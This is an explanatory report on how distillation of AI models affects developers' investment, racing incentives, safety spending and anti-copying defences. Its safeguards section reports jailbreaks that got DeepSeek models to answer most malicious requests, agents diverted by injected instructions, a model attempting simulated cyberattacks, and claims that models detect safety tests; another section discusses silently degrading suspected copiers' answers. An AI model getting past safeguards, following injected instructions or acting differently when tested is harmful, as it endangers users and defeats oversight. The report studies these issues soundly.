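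That conclusion assumes that rivals do not change their plans in response, so Zhang and colleagues also simulated two developers that choose when to release new versions. When a release costs 0.6 per cent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four times a year. A planner who counted customers' gains would have each release 6 to 12 times a year, and a cartel would have each release 3 times. In the demand estimates behind the simulation, a developer that moves slightly ahead of two equal rivals raises its share from 27 to 46 per cent, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14 per cent. Closely matched developers therefore have the same reason to pull ahead that Aghion described.

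The planner in these calculations counts only profits, customers' gains and the cost of building models. If a dangerous model harmed anyone else, faster releases would have less social value, which could reverse the result.

### What happens as open-weight models get closer

Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight version on the marketplace fell by about half. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a narrowing of that size, applied to the market's latest quarter, would raise the outside option's share from 19 to 39 per cent and lower the ratio from 0.74 to 0.51.

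The lower ratio means that a developer improving its model would win more of its customers from the outside option and fewer from profitable rivals. The developer's own profit would therefore understate the improvement's value to society by more than before. If copying helps to narrow the gap, it strengthens the case that leaders invest too little, even while customers benefit from better open models. The lower ratio doesn't mean that investment falls by a third, or that it falls at all.

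In the actual market, the outside option's share instead fell from 27 per cent before May 2025 to 15 per cent afterwards, which raised the ratio from 0.64 to 0.79. Customers seem to have concentrated on a few frontier versions, even as open-weight models improved. The figure of 0.51 is therefore a calculation of what a stronger outside option would do, and the market had not yet reached that level.

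In the same model's estimate, if every closed developer stopped improving, each would lose about 41 per cent of its share to open-weight models in a year at the present gap, and 66 per cent once the gap had narrowed. The losses would be smaller if open-weight developers relied so heavily on copying that they slowed down too.

### Leaderboards and the direction of investment

Competition can also affect which capabilities developers invest in. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled developers that divide their investment among skills such as mathematics, programming and science. Each developer tries to maximise its wins in head-to-head comparisons, minus the cost of its investment. The ranking gives each skill the same weight for every developer, which can lead them to build similar models.

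Whether developers invest in the same skills depends on what each is good at. If two developers turn money into capabilities in exactly the same way, one possible outcome in the theoretical model is that they make identical investments. Even very different developers can end up with nearly the same mix of skills, because one heavily weighted skill brings both of them the most wins. But if each has a large enough advantage in a different skill, they specialise.

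In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills. Each is four times as effective in its own speciality as in its rival's, and invests only in its own. In this example, developers specialise this way only if that advantage is at least two to one. If copying made a developer more than half as effective in its rival's speciality as the rival, it would start investing there too. The paper does not model copying, but the example suggests how copying could make rival AI models more alike without lowering total investment.

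The real data show only part of that convergence. Raman and colleagues used votes from LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and usage data from OpenRouter. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, and more of them clustered near the top. Yet they kept distinct strengths, and customers spread their usage across more developers. Those strengths give customers a reason to pay for more than one model, which protects some of the developers' return on investment.

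### What companies spend

Total spending has risen steeply during the period of alleged copying. According to figures collected by Zhang and colleagues, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and forecasts made that year put the 2026 total above $500 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By October 2026, their plans for the year totaled as much as $740 billion, based on figures reported by Fortune.

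DeepSeek's R1 was the clearest test of whether a cheap rival would deter investment. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, observed that the large technology companies "doubled down" on infrastructure after its release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), compares how investors reacted to R1 and to Moonshot's Kimi K3. It reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

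| Company | Price change around R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Price change around K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No figure | −1.8% |

R1 came with claims of very low costs, which made investors doubt the demand for chips. K3 was priced closer to the American frontier models, and the developers that lost most were Chinese companies selling similar open-weight models. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as one more credible supplier, and that companies with little to sell besides a model had the most to lose. The market moves are weak evidence for this, because earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices in July, and trading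 in the OpenAI and Anthropic futures may have been thin. Still, if capital becomes scarcer for any developers after a good open model appears, other followers may be affected before the American leaders.

Copying has not replaced the followers' research. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and Epoch AI finds that experiments also take most of the compute at leading developers.

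### Why rising spending does not settle the question

Spending can rise even if copying reduces it. If the four American companies spend $740 billion in 2026 but would have spent $800 billion without copying, then copying has reduced their spending by $60 billion, although the published total still shows rapid growth. The rapid growth in demand for AI could hide an effect of that size.

Most capital spending goes on data centres and chips, which companies use to serve customers as well as to create new models. Taboga argues that cheaper models led people to use AI more, which increased demand for hardware. If so, copying could raise spending on data centres while reducing spending on new models. The four-company total also excludes Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers with the most to lose from copying.

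Gross spending on models is also misleading. Zhang and colleagues estimate that net investment in model versions is only 14 to 24 per cent of gross spending, with the rest replacing value that older versions have lost. If copying made versions lose value faster, developers might spend more just to keep their position.

A better test would compare the same developers' spending on research that rivals can copy and research that they cannot, before and after copying became easier. Rivals can copy a model's programming skill through an API, for example, but not the design of a data centre. If spending on programming skill grew by 40 per cent and spending on data-centre design grew by 70 per cent, copying might explain some of the difference. Developers do not publish budgets in enough detail to make this comparison.

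### Holding models back and hiding their reasoning

A leading developer worried about copying can restrict access to a model instead of cancelling it. Epoch AI points out that leaders could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. A private model can still pay for itself if it speeds up the developer's own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this speedup was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow.

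Restricting sales to prevent copying gives up a lot of revenue. Suppose the leader in the worked example could prevent copying by selling only to trusted customers, and earned $80m a month from them, or $960m over the year. Selling to everyone would bring in $1,280m if a copy took four months to arrive, but only $860m if it took one. On these figures, restricting sales brings in more only if a copy would otherwise appear in less than about 1.7 months.

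Developers may hold a model back for reasons other than copying, such as safety concerns or a shortage of chips to run it. A closed release is poor evidence that a developer fears copying, because developers may keep the weights of their best models private even if nobody is distilling them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) found that a developer generally prefers a closed release as its model gets better, because it can earn enough from subscriptions and licences without outside companies improving the model. This matches Google's practice of publishing weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

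The Frontier Model Forum lists the extraction of hidden reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Taboga argues that hiding or summarising these traces makes distillation more expensive without raising the price of ordinary use. Customers pay no more, but they lose the chance to check how the model reached its answer. *The Distillation Game*, one of the few papers to model distillation itself as a strategic contest, starts from this trade-off, in which outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. The paper does not estimate how the trade-off changes a developer's research budget.

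### Moving effort into products

Leaders can also invest in things that a copied model does not include. Taboga lists the software that manages a model's work, connections to other programs, up-to-date search results, the hardware to serve customers, and contracts that promise security and support. A company that has built its programming workflow around Claude Code has to rebuild and retest parts of that workflow before switching to another model. Soon after Moonshot released K3, demand exceeded its hardware capacity and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions.

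This protection has limits. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 per cent of usage on OpenRouter in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026, although their absolute usage grew nearly fortyfold. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and large businesses with their own contracts probably move more slowly.

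*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users and learns to do this more cheaply over time. If that experience is useful only with the original model, the company has a reason to stay when a competitor arrives. If the experience transfers to other models, the developer finds it harder to keep the company as a customer. Leading developers therefore have an incentive to spend on features that make their models costly to leave. Some of these features help customers, while others mainly trap them. This spending counts towards total AI investment but need not produce a more capable model.

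### Microsoft's decision not to distill

According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the company built the model of that name without distilling other developers' models. It pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, then ran thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, starting from a version that had never trained on reasoning traces. It trained three specialist versions, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpful and safe behaviour, and then combined them.

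Microsoft's model, trained without a rival's traces, scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Microsoft describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many tests. This shows that a rich developer can build a strong reasoning model without a rival's traces. Microsoft did not publish a comparison with a distilled version, so the results don't show how much extra it cost to do without them.

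Microsoft argues that abilities learned by imitating another model lack the "steerability and robustness" needed for long periods of reinforcement learning. If that is right, copying is a poor basis for continued progress, which gives developers a technical reason to pay for independent work. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to do so, because it could tell business customers that the training data was "clean" and "enterprise-grade".

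The company still learned from its competitors' publications. It followed the design of Google's Gemma 3 for the attention layers and an Nvidia design for the model's specialised sub-networks. It also used OpenAI's published method of splitting text into tokens because that method fitted its existing tools, although its own methods had sometimes worked better.

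## How copying and racing affect safety spending

Developers' safety spending covers research into how models misbehave, testing before release, and safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests). Copying could undermine this work. A leader with rivals close behind has less time for testing and less income to pay for it. A copier may reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. Leaders may also divert money from safety to keeping copiers out.

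In the worked example from the section on cheap copying, a copy that arrives after 4 months cuts the leader's income over the year from $2,400m to $1,280m. If the leader always spent 5 per cent of its income on safety, its safety budget would fall from $120m to $64m. But a company can change that percentage, and most research on the subject is about how competition affects that choice.

### Why a narrow lead makes a leader less careful

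*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

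A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it wins. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Overtaking therefore pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the most safety the leader can afford is

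*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent.

Extra teams increase the danger in this version of the model because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance is only 50 per cent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, because rivals who discover that they are far apart may compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners.

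### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) divides the pressure to race into parts and estimates the size of each. In the main example, three developers each decide how much of their compute to put into capability research. The example covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three developers.

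A lab accepts another month of delay only if this removes enough hazard, meaning accumulated risk of catastrophe. The reduction it requires is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. In Gan's main example this comes to 8.3 per cent a month. The preference for earlier profits contributes 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The contest for the prize contributes the remaining 7.5. A common rule that set the same pace for all the labs would require a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

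| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not help a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
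| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab already counted all the hazard it adds, removing the contest would close only a further 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of these two figures is 65 per cent. This average falls to 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

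These figures are illustrations, as Gan acknowledges. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that labs would devote half their compute to research. The contest therefore looks large partly because Gan assumed a fast race that the other forces in the model could not explain.

Gan also assumes that safety research takes up 5 per cent of compute in all these cases. When Gan raises it to 25 per cent for every lab, the racing labs increase capability research to 75 per cent and leave no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also sets the pace. Competition can therefore make a safety budget less effective even if the budget stays the same.

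### When two rivals can both hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can at any time change how fast they develop AI. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Gan summarises the paper as finding that low risk sustains endless racing, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The paper also identifies a middle range of risk in which either racing or restraint can last. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If the effective hazard of racing is below 0.5 in the model's units, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. Above 1, endless racing at every stage is not an equilibrium.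 Between these values, each firm does best by racing if its rival always races, but both would earn more if they kept pace with safety.

### Which way easier copying pushes

These models leave out distillation. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability before the race starts, so no team learns from another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can catch up only through its own development, and its top speed is the same as the leader's. In Gan's main case, labs keep their findings private.

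Gan also considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances the shared frontier, so each lab bears the full hazard it adds, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Distillation falls between the two extremes because copies arrive late and are incomplete. Gan notes that delaying publication gives the first lab a head start and restores part of the contest.

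In Armstrong's formula, copying lowers safety by shortening the lead, but it may also raise safety by reducing enmity, since losing matters less to a team that can soon offer something similar. If the lead fell from 0.4 to 0.2, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 to keep safety at 0.8. Copying therefore makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it shortens the lead.

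In Gan's model, labs start level and gain a lead by moving faster. Copying makes that lead less valuable, and if a head start mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. But copying could also bring a fourth lab into the race, which would raise the chance to 81 per cent. By Gan's formula, the prize would then have to shrink by about 37 per cent for each of the four labs to be as willing to slow down as each was when there were three.

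Copying could also make restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With the growth rates above, a firm that raced undetected for half a unit of time would gain a lead that raised its profits by 28 per cent compared with a level race. The lead would last until a disaster, because the rival could never go faster than the firm. If the rival could copy, the lead would soon disappear, so the firm would gain less by breaking an understanding to go slowly.

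The effect also depends on whether the rival needs the leader's model. Suppose the leader in the worked example spends an extra month on safety tests, and its model still becomes obsolete on the same date. A rival that copies has to wait for the leader's outputs, so its release also slips by a month, and the leader loses only $60m. If the rival is building its model independently and will release it on a fixed date, the leader loses $200m. A rival that depends on distillation therefore puts less pressure on the leader to skip tests than an independent rival does, unless it can copy another leader instead.

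### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 points available in a round.

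A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose all their points. The chance of this was the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had made that choice. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser kept whatever they had earned.

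The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players behaved almost identically at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference, since a figure caption reports fewer unsafe choices in the 10 per cent group but the regressions suggest more.

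The main findings come from exploratory analysis. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. That would raise the probability of switching from 50 to 65 per cent, for example. In a separate analysis that allowed for general differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

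The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead was instead estimated to raise those odds. A simpler analysis that averaged over these situations found no clear effect of being ahead or behind.

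The experiment shows that people may respond to a rival's risk-taking when the rules reward speed. It cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. Players could not copy a rival or set a safety budget. Companies also have boards, customers, regulators and reputations, and their failures can harm people outside the race.

AI agents are not a good substitute for human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play versions of the game. Some models could repeat the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and changing the required answer format could change their choices.

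### When customers pay for safety

Companies may invest in safety because it helps them sell their products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice. The agency bears the cost of such mistakes, which it can reduce by training the model further or paying the provider to do so.

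In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, which help an agency take customers from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because it has to share the benefit with its customers. For example, extra training might cost the provider $6m and save an agency $10m. If the access fee splits the saving equally, the provider receives $5m and so would lose $1m on training that would gain the two of them $4m overall.

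Copying changes this calculation if the copy has the same safeguards. To extend the example, suppose the agency can get an equally capable copy for free. The provider can still charge $5m for its model's extra safety if the copy lacks it, but can't charge anything if the copy is just as safe. A leader therefore has more reason to invest in safety when copiers reproduce only its model's abilities.

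Customers have much less reason to pay to prevent harm to other people. A bank would pay for a model that resists attacks on its accounts, but it gains little if the provider stops a stranger from using the model to design a weapon. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

Copying another developer's safety research can benefit the public, but it raises the same problem of who pays for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such research has high upfront costs and benefits competitors, so developers probably do too little of it. If one developer spends $20m on a safety method that is worth $8m to each of five developers, including itself, the industry gains a net $20m, but the developer that paid loses $12m.

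### Safety budgets and Anthropic's pause commitments

No leading developer publishes a safety budget or safety headcount that outsiders can compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's published figure for research computing does not separate safety work from capability work. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

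Even published safety budgets would be hard to compare. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so one company could count the work as safety and another as product development. To test whether copying reduces safety spending, researchers would need several years of budgets that define safety spending the same way. A developer's safety spending could also rise every year while falling as a share of its research budget.

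In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This argument applies whether or not rivals copy. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, other industry leaders, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon supported the idea.

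In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as further evidence.

Gan's calculations partly support each side. If one of the three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds everyone. The lab's rivals also slow down, cutting the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. But Gan finds that when the prize is smaller, rivals can respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

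On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord does not limit speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

### Safeguards in the accused developers' models

Models from developers accused of copying have often done badly in safety tests. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The commerce secretary presented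 the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The test doesn't show how much better the American models' safeguards would have worked, because the institutes had switched those safeguards off.

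The accused developers' models also differ in safety. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The Chinese institute CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and put nine of them at medium risk, according to ChinAI. CAICT kept most of the detailed results anonymous, so outsiders can't use them to compare the companies.

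Weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the institute's warning that today's leading hacking abilities may soon become available "without the same safeguards". A shorter lag leaves defenders less time to fix weaknesses, whether the follower copied the leader or worked independently.

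### Whether distillation causes weak safeguards

A copier cannot get some safeguards from a model's answers. Developers of closed models often run separate filters that check requests and replies. A copier may see what the filters block, but it still has to build its own. If it publishes its model's weights, other people can run the model without those filters.

Distillation can weaken or pass on the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that models trained on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks became better at those tasks but more willing to answer harmful requests. The format of the training prompts made the problem worse. The experiments updated only a small set of added weights, and other AI models judged the answers, so the size of the effect could differ in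 a large developer's training.

*SafeSteer* (2026) used distillation to make student models safer. Its teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the students became safer without becoming too cautious. Traits can also pass from teacher to student through text unrelated to those traits. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that tests of distilled models usually cover whether abilities have transferred, but not whether safety traits have.

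If a developer copies a rival's model by collecting only its programming answers, the new model won't learn much about when to refuse. The developer could add the rival model's refusals to the training data, write its own, or test the finished model and train it again. Even if distillation weakens a model's safeguards, the developer still decides whether to repair them before release.

Chinese developers can train models to refuse when they want to. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Its rate of censorship in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. DeepSeek had trained R1-0528 to avoid politically sensitive subjects, but the model still answered 94 per cent of malicious requests after a common jailbreak.

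The amount of alleged copying is also a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks. Anthropic attributed about 12 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to DeepSeek in its September report, yet Alibaba's model resisted the old jailbreak and DeepSeek's did not. One jailbreak is a narrow test, and both companies may have copied more than Anthropic detected. Still, the evidence suggests that resistance depends more on developers' priorities than on distillation itself. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model, one on a rival's answers and one on its own, then giving both the same safety training and comparing their refusals.

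### What leaders give up to keep copiers out

Leading developers employ people to detect suspicious accounts, secure their weights and hide their models' reasoning. They have published no figures for this spending, and there is no public evidence that it came out of their safety budgets. Some of the work also improves safety, because monitoring can catch criminals as well as copiers, and protecting a model's weights stops a thief from removing its safeguards.

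Secrecy may harm safety more than the cost of protection does. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can warn those who need to defend against it, but rivals also learn from the warning how far its research has advanced. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) finds that a warning can lead a rival to make its next investment sooner, and that advanced developers withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose. In the model, paying developers to report produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. A confidential channel for some warnings can reduce this effect.

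Keeping a new model private protects it from distillation but also hides progress from rivals that might otherwise agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can develop a model in secret, the more it gains by breaking such an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that if firms can barely observe each other, a race that continues until disaster can become self-enforcing. An outside evaluator based at each company could report the company's progress without giving competitors the model's answers to train on.

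## Whether access controls and law can change the incentive

Companies and governments can deter copying by making it more expensive, slower or more likely to bring a penalty. In the worked example, let *L* be the lag in months, *C* the cost of copying, and *q* the chance of a penalty that costs the copier *F*. The copier's profit, in millions of dollars, is then

60(12 − *L*) − *C* − *qF*.

Several small changes can together cancel the copier's original $180m profit. A delay of a month and a half, $50m of extra cost and a 10 per cent chance of losing $400m would be enough.

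Charging more for a model's answers would do little by itself to deter copying. Even at $150 per million tokens, ten times the price assumed earlier, the 4 billion used to train the Qwen models to reason would cost only $600,000. Defences have to reduce how much useful text a copier can collect, or how quickly.

### Identity checks, monitoring and hidden reasoning

Anthropic has tightened identity checks on the kinds of account fraudsters used most and built classifiers that look for signs of distillation in its traffic, according to Just Security. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscribers whose usage is out of proportion to what they pay.

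Honest customers can look much like copiers. A start-up may go from nothing to heavy use on the day it launches, and a researcher testing a model may send it thousands of similar questions. Closer monitoring also means the provider examines more of what its customers write, and it doesn't help much when a copier buys records of other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection.

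Anthropic's newest defence protects Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue its work. *Preserved thinking*, published by Anthropic, explains that the API now rejects a request if the customer has changed the earlier part of the conversation. The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

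Developers had legitimate reasons to make such changes, such as shortening a long conversation or giving an agent new tools partway through a job. Some must now either rewrite their software or have the API drop the affected reasoning, in which case Claude may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has added features that serve some of the same purposes under the new rule.

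In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". If a copier once needed three weeks to collect its reasoning data, a tenfold cut would stretch this to 30 weeks, adding about six months to its lag and making copying unprofitable in the worked example.

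The real delay is probably much shorter. A copier could train on less data, use Claude's ordinary answers, or switch to another provider or an open-weight model. Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it detects, so its figure would be too favorable if some copiers had become harder to detect.

### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

The September advisory recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that copiers gain less from the data. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want providers to do this without telling the user, and only where they have high confidence.

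The objection to giving suspected copiers altered answers is that providers will sometimes suspect the wrong people. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 3,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the copiers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 2,700 copiers and 9,970 honest customers, so nearly four in five of those who get altered answers will be honest. To bring honest customers below a tenth of those flagged, the detector could wrongly flag only about 3 in every 10,000 of them.

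Secrecy makes each mistake worse, because a customer who gets a subtly wrong answer instead of an error message may not know to complain or use another model, and may put the answer into a product or a scientific paper.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an online essay, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's restrictions on research into frontier models, which the company applied without telling users. The essay argues that the line between such research and other AI research, including safety work, is blurry, and that Anthropic's classifiers have often blocked harmless requests. It contrasts these silent restrictions with the handling of suspected distillation, where Fable passes the request to a weaker Claude model and tells the user. A copier then gets less useful data, and an honest customer still knows what happened.

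A provider that slightly alters everyone's answers doesn't need to identify copiers, but then everyone gets a worse product. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examine one such method, which lowers a student model's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent. They find that whether the method counts as effective depends on how capable the tester assumes the attacker is. They warn that companies and regulators who overlook this could rely on protection that doesn't exist.

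### Sharing intelligence with competitors

If one provider blocks a copier and the others don't, the copier can switch to another provider's model. Providers could raise the copier's costs everywhere at once by sharing what they know about suspicious accounts, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what companies shared through the Frontier Model Forum.

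According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably survive a court challenge, but cautious company lawyers will hold it back until someone clarifies the rules. There is a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing cybersecurity information. Congress wrote a protection into law the following year.

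The harm to honest users depends on what providers share. Sharing a list of banned customers could shut a wrongly accused company out of every leading model, whereas attack patterns reveal little about anyone. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to a Senate committee in April, favours measures like shared threat intelligence because they also help against other kinds of misuse. Toner added that developers must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks from governments and the public.

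### What the law protects

Copyright probably gives a provider little help. In the United States it protects original expression by a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a federal appeals court confirmed that an AI system cannot be the author. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, concludes that if nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, training another model on them is not infringement, at least under traditional doctrine. Copyright also does not cover systems or methods of operation, a limit that courts applied to a spreadsheet program's menus in *Lotus v. Borland*. The same limit makes a model's general way of solving problems hard to protect.

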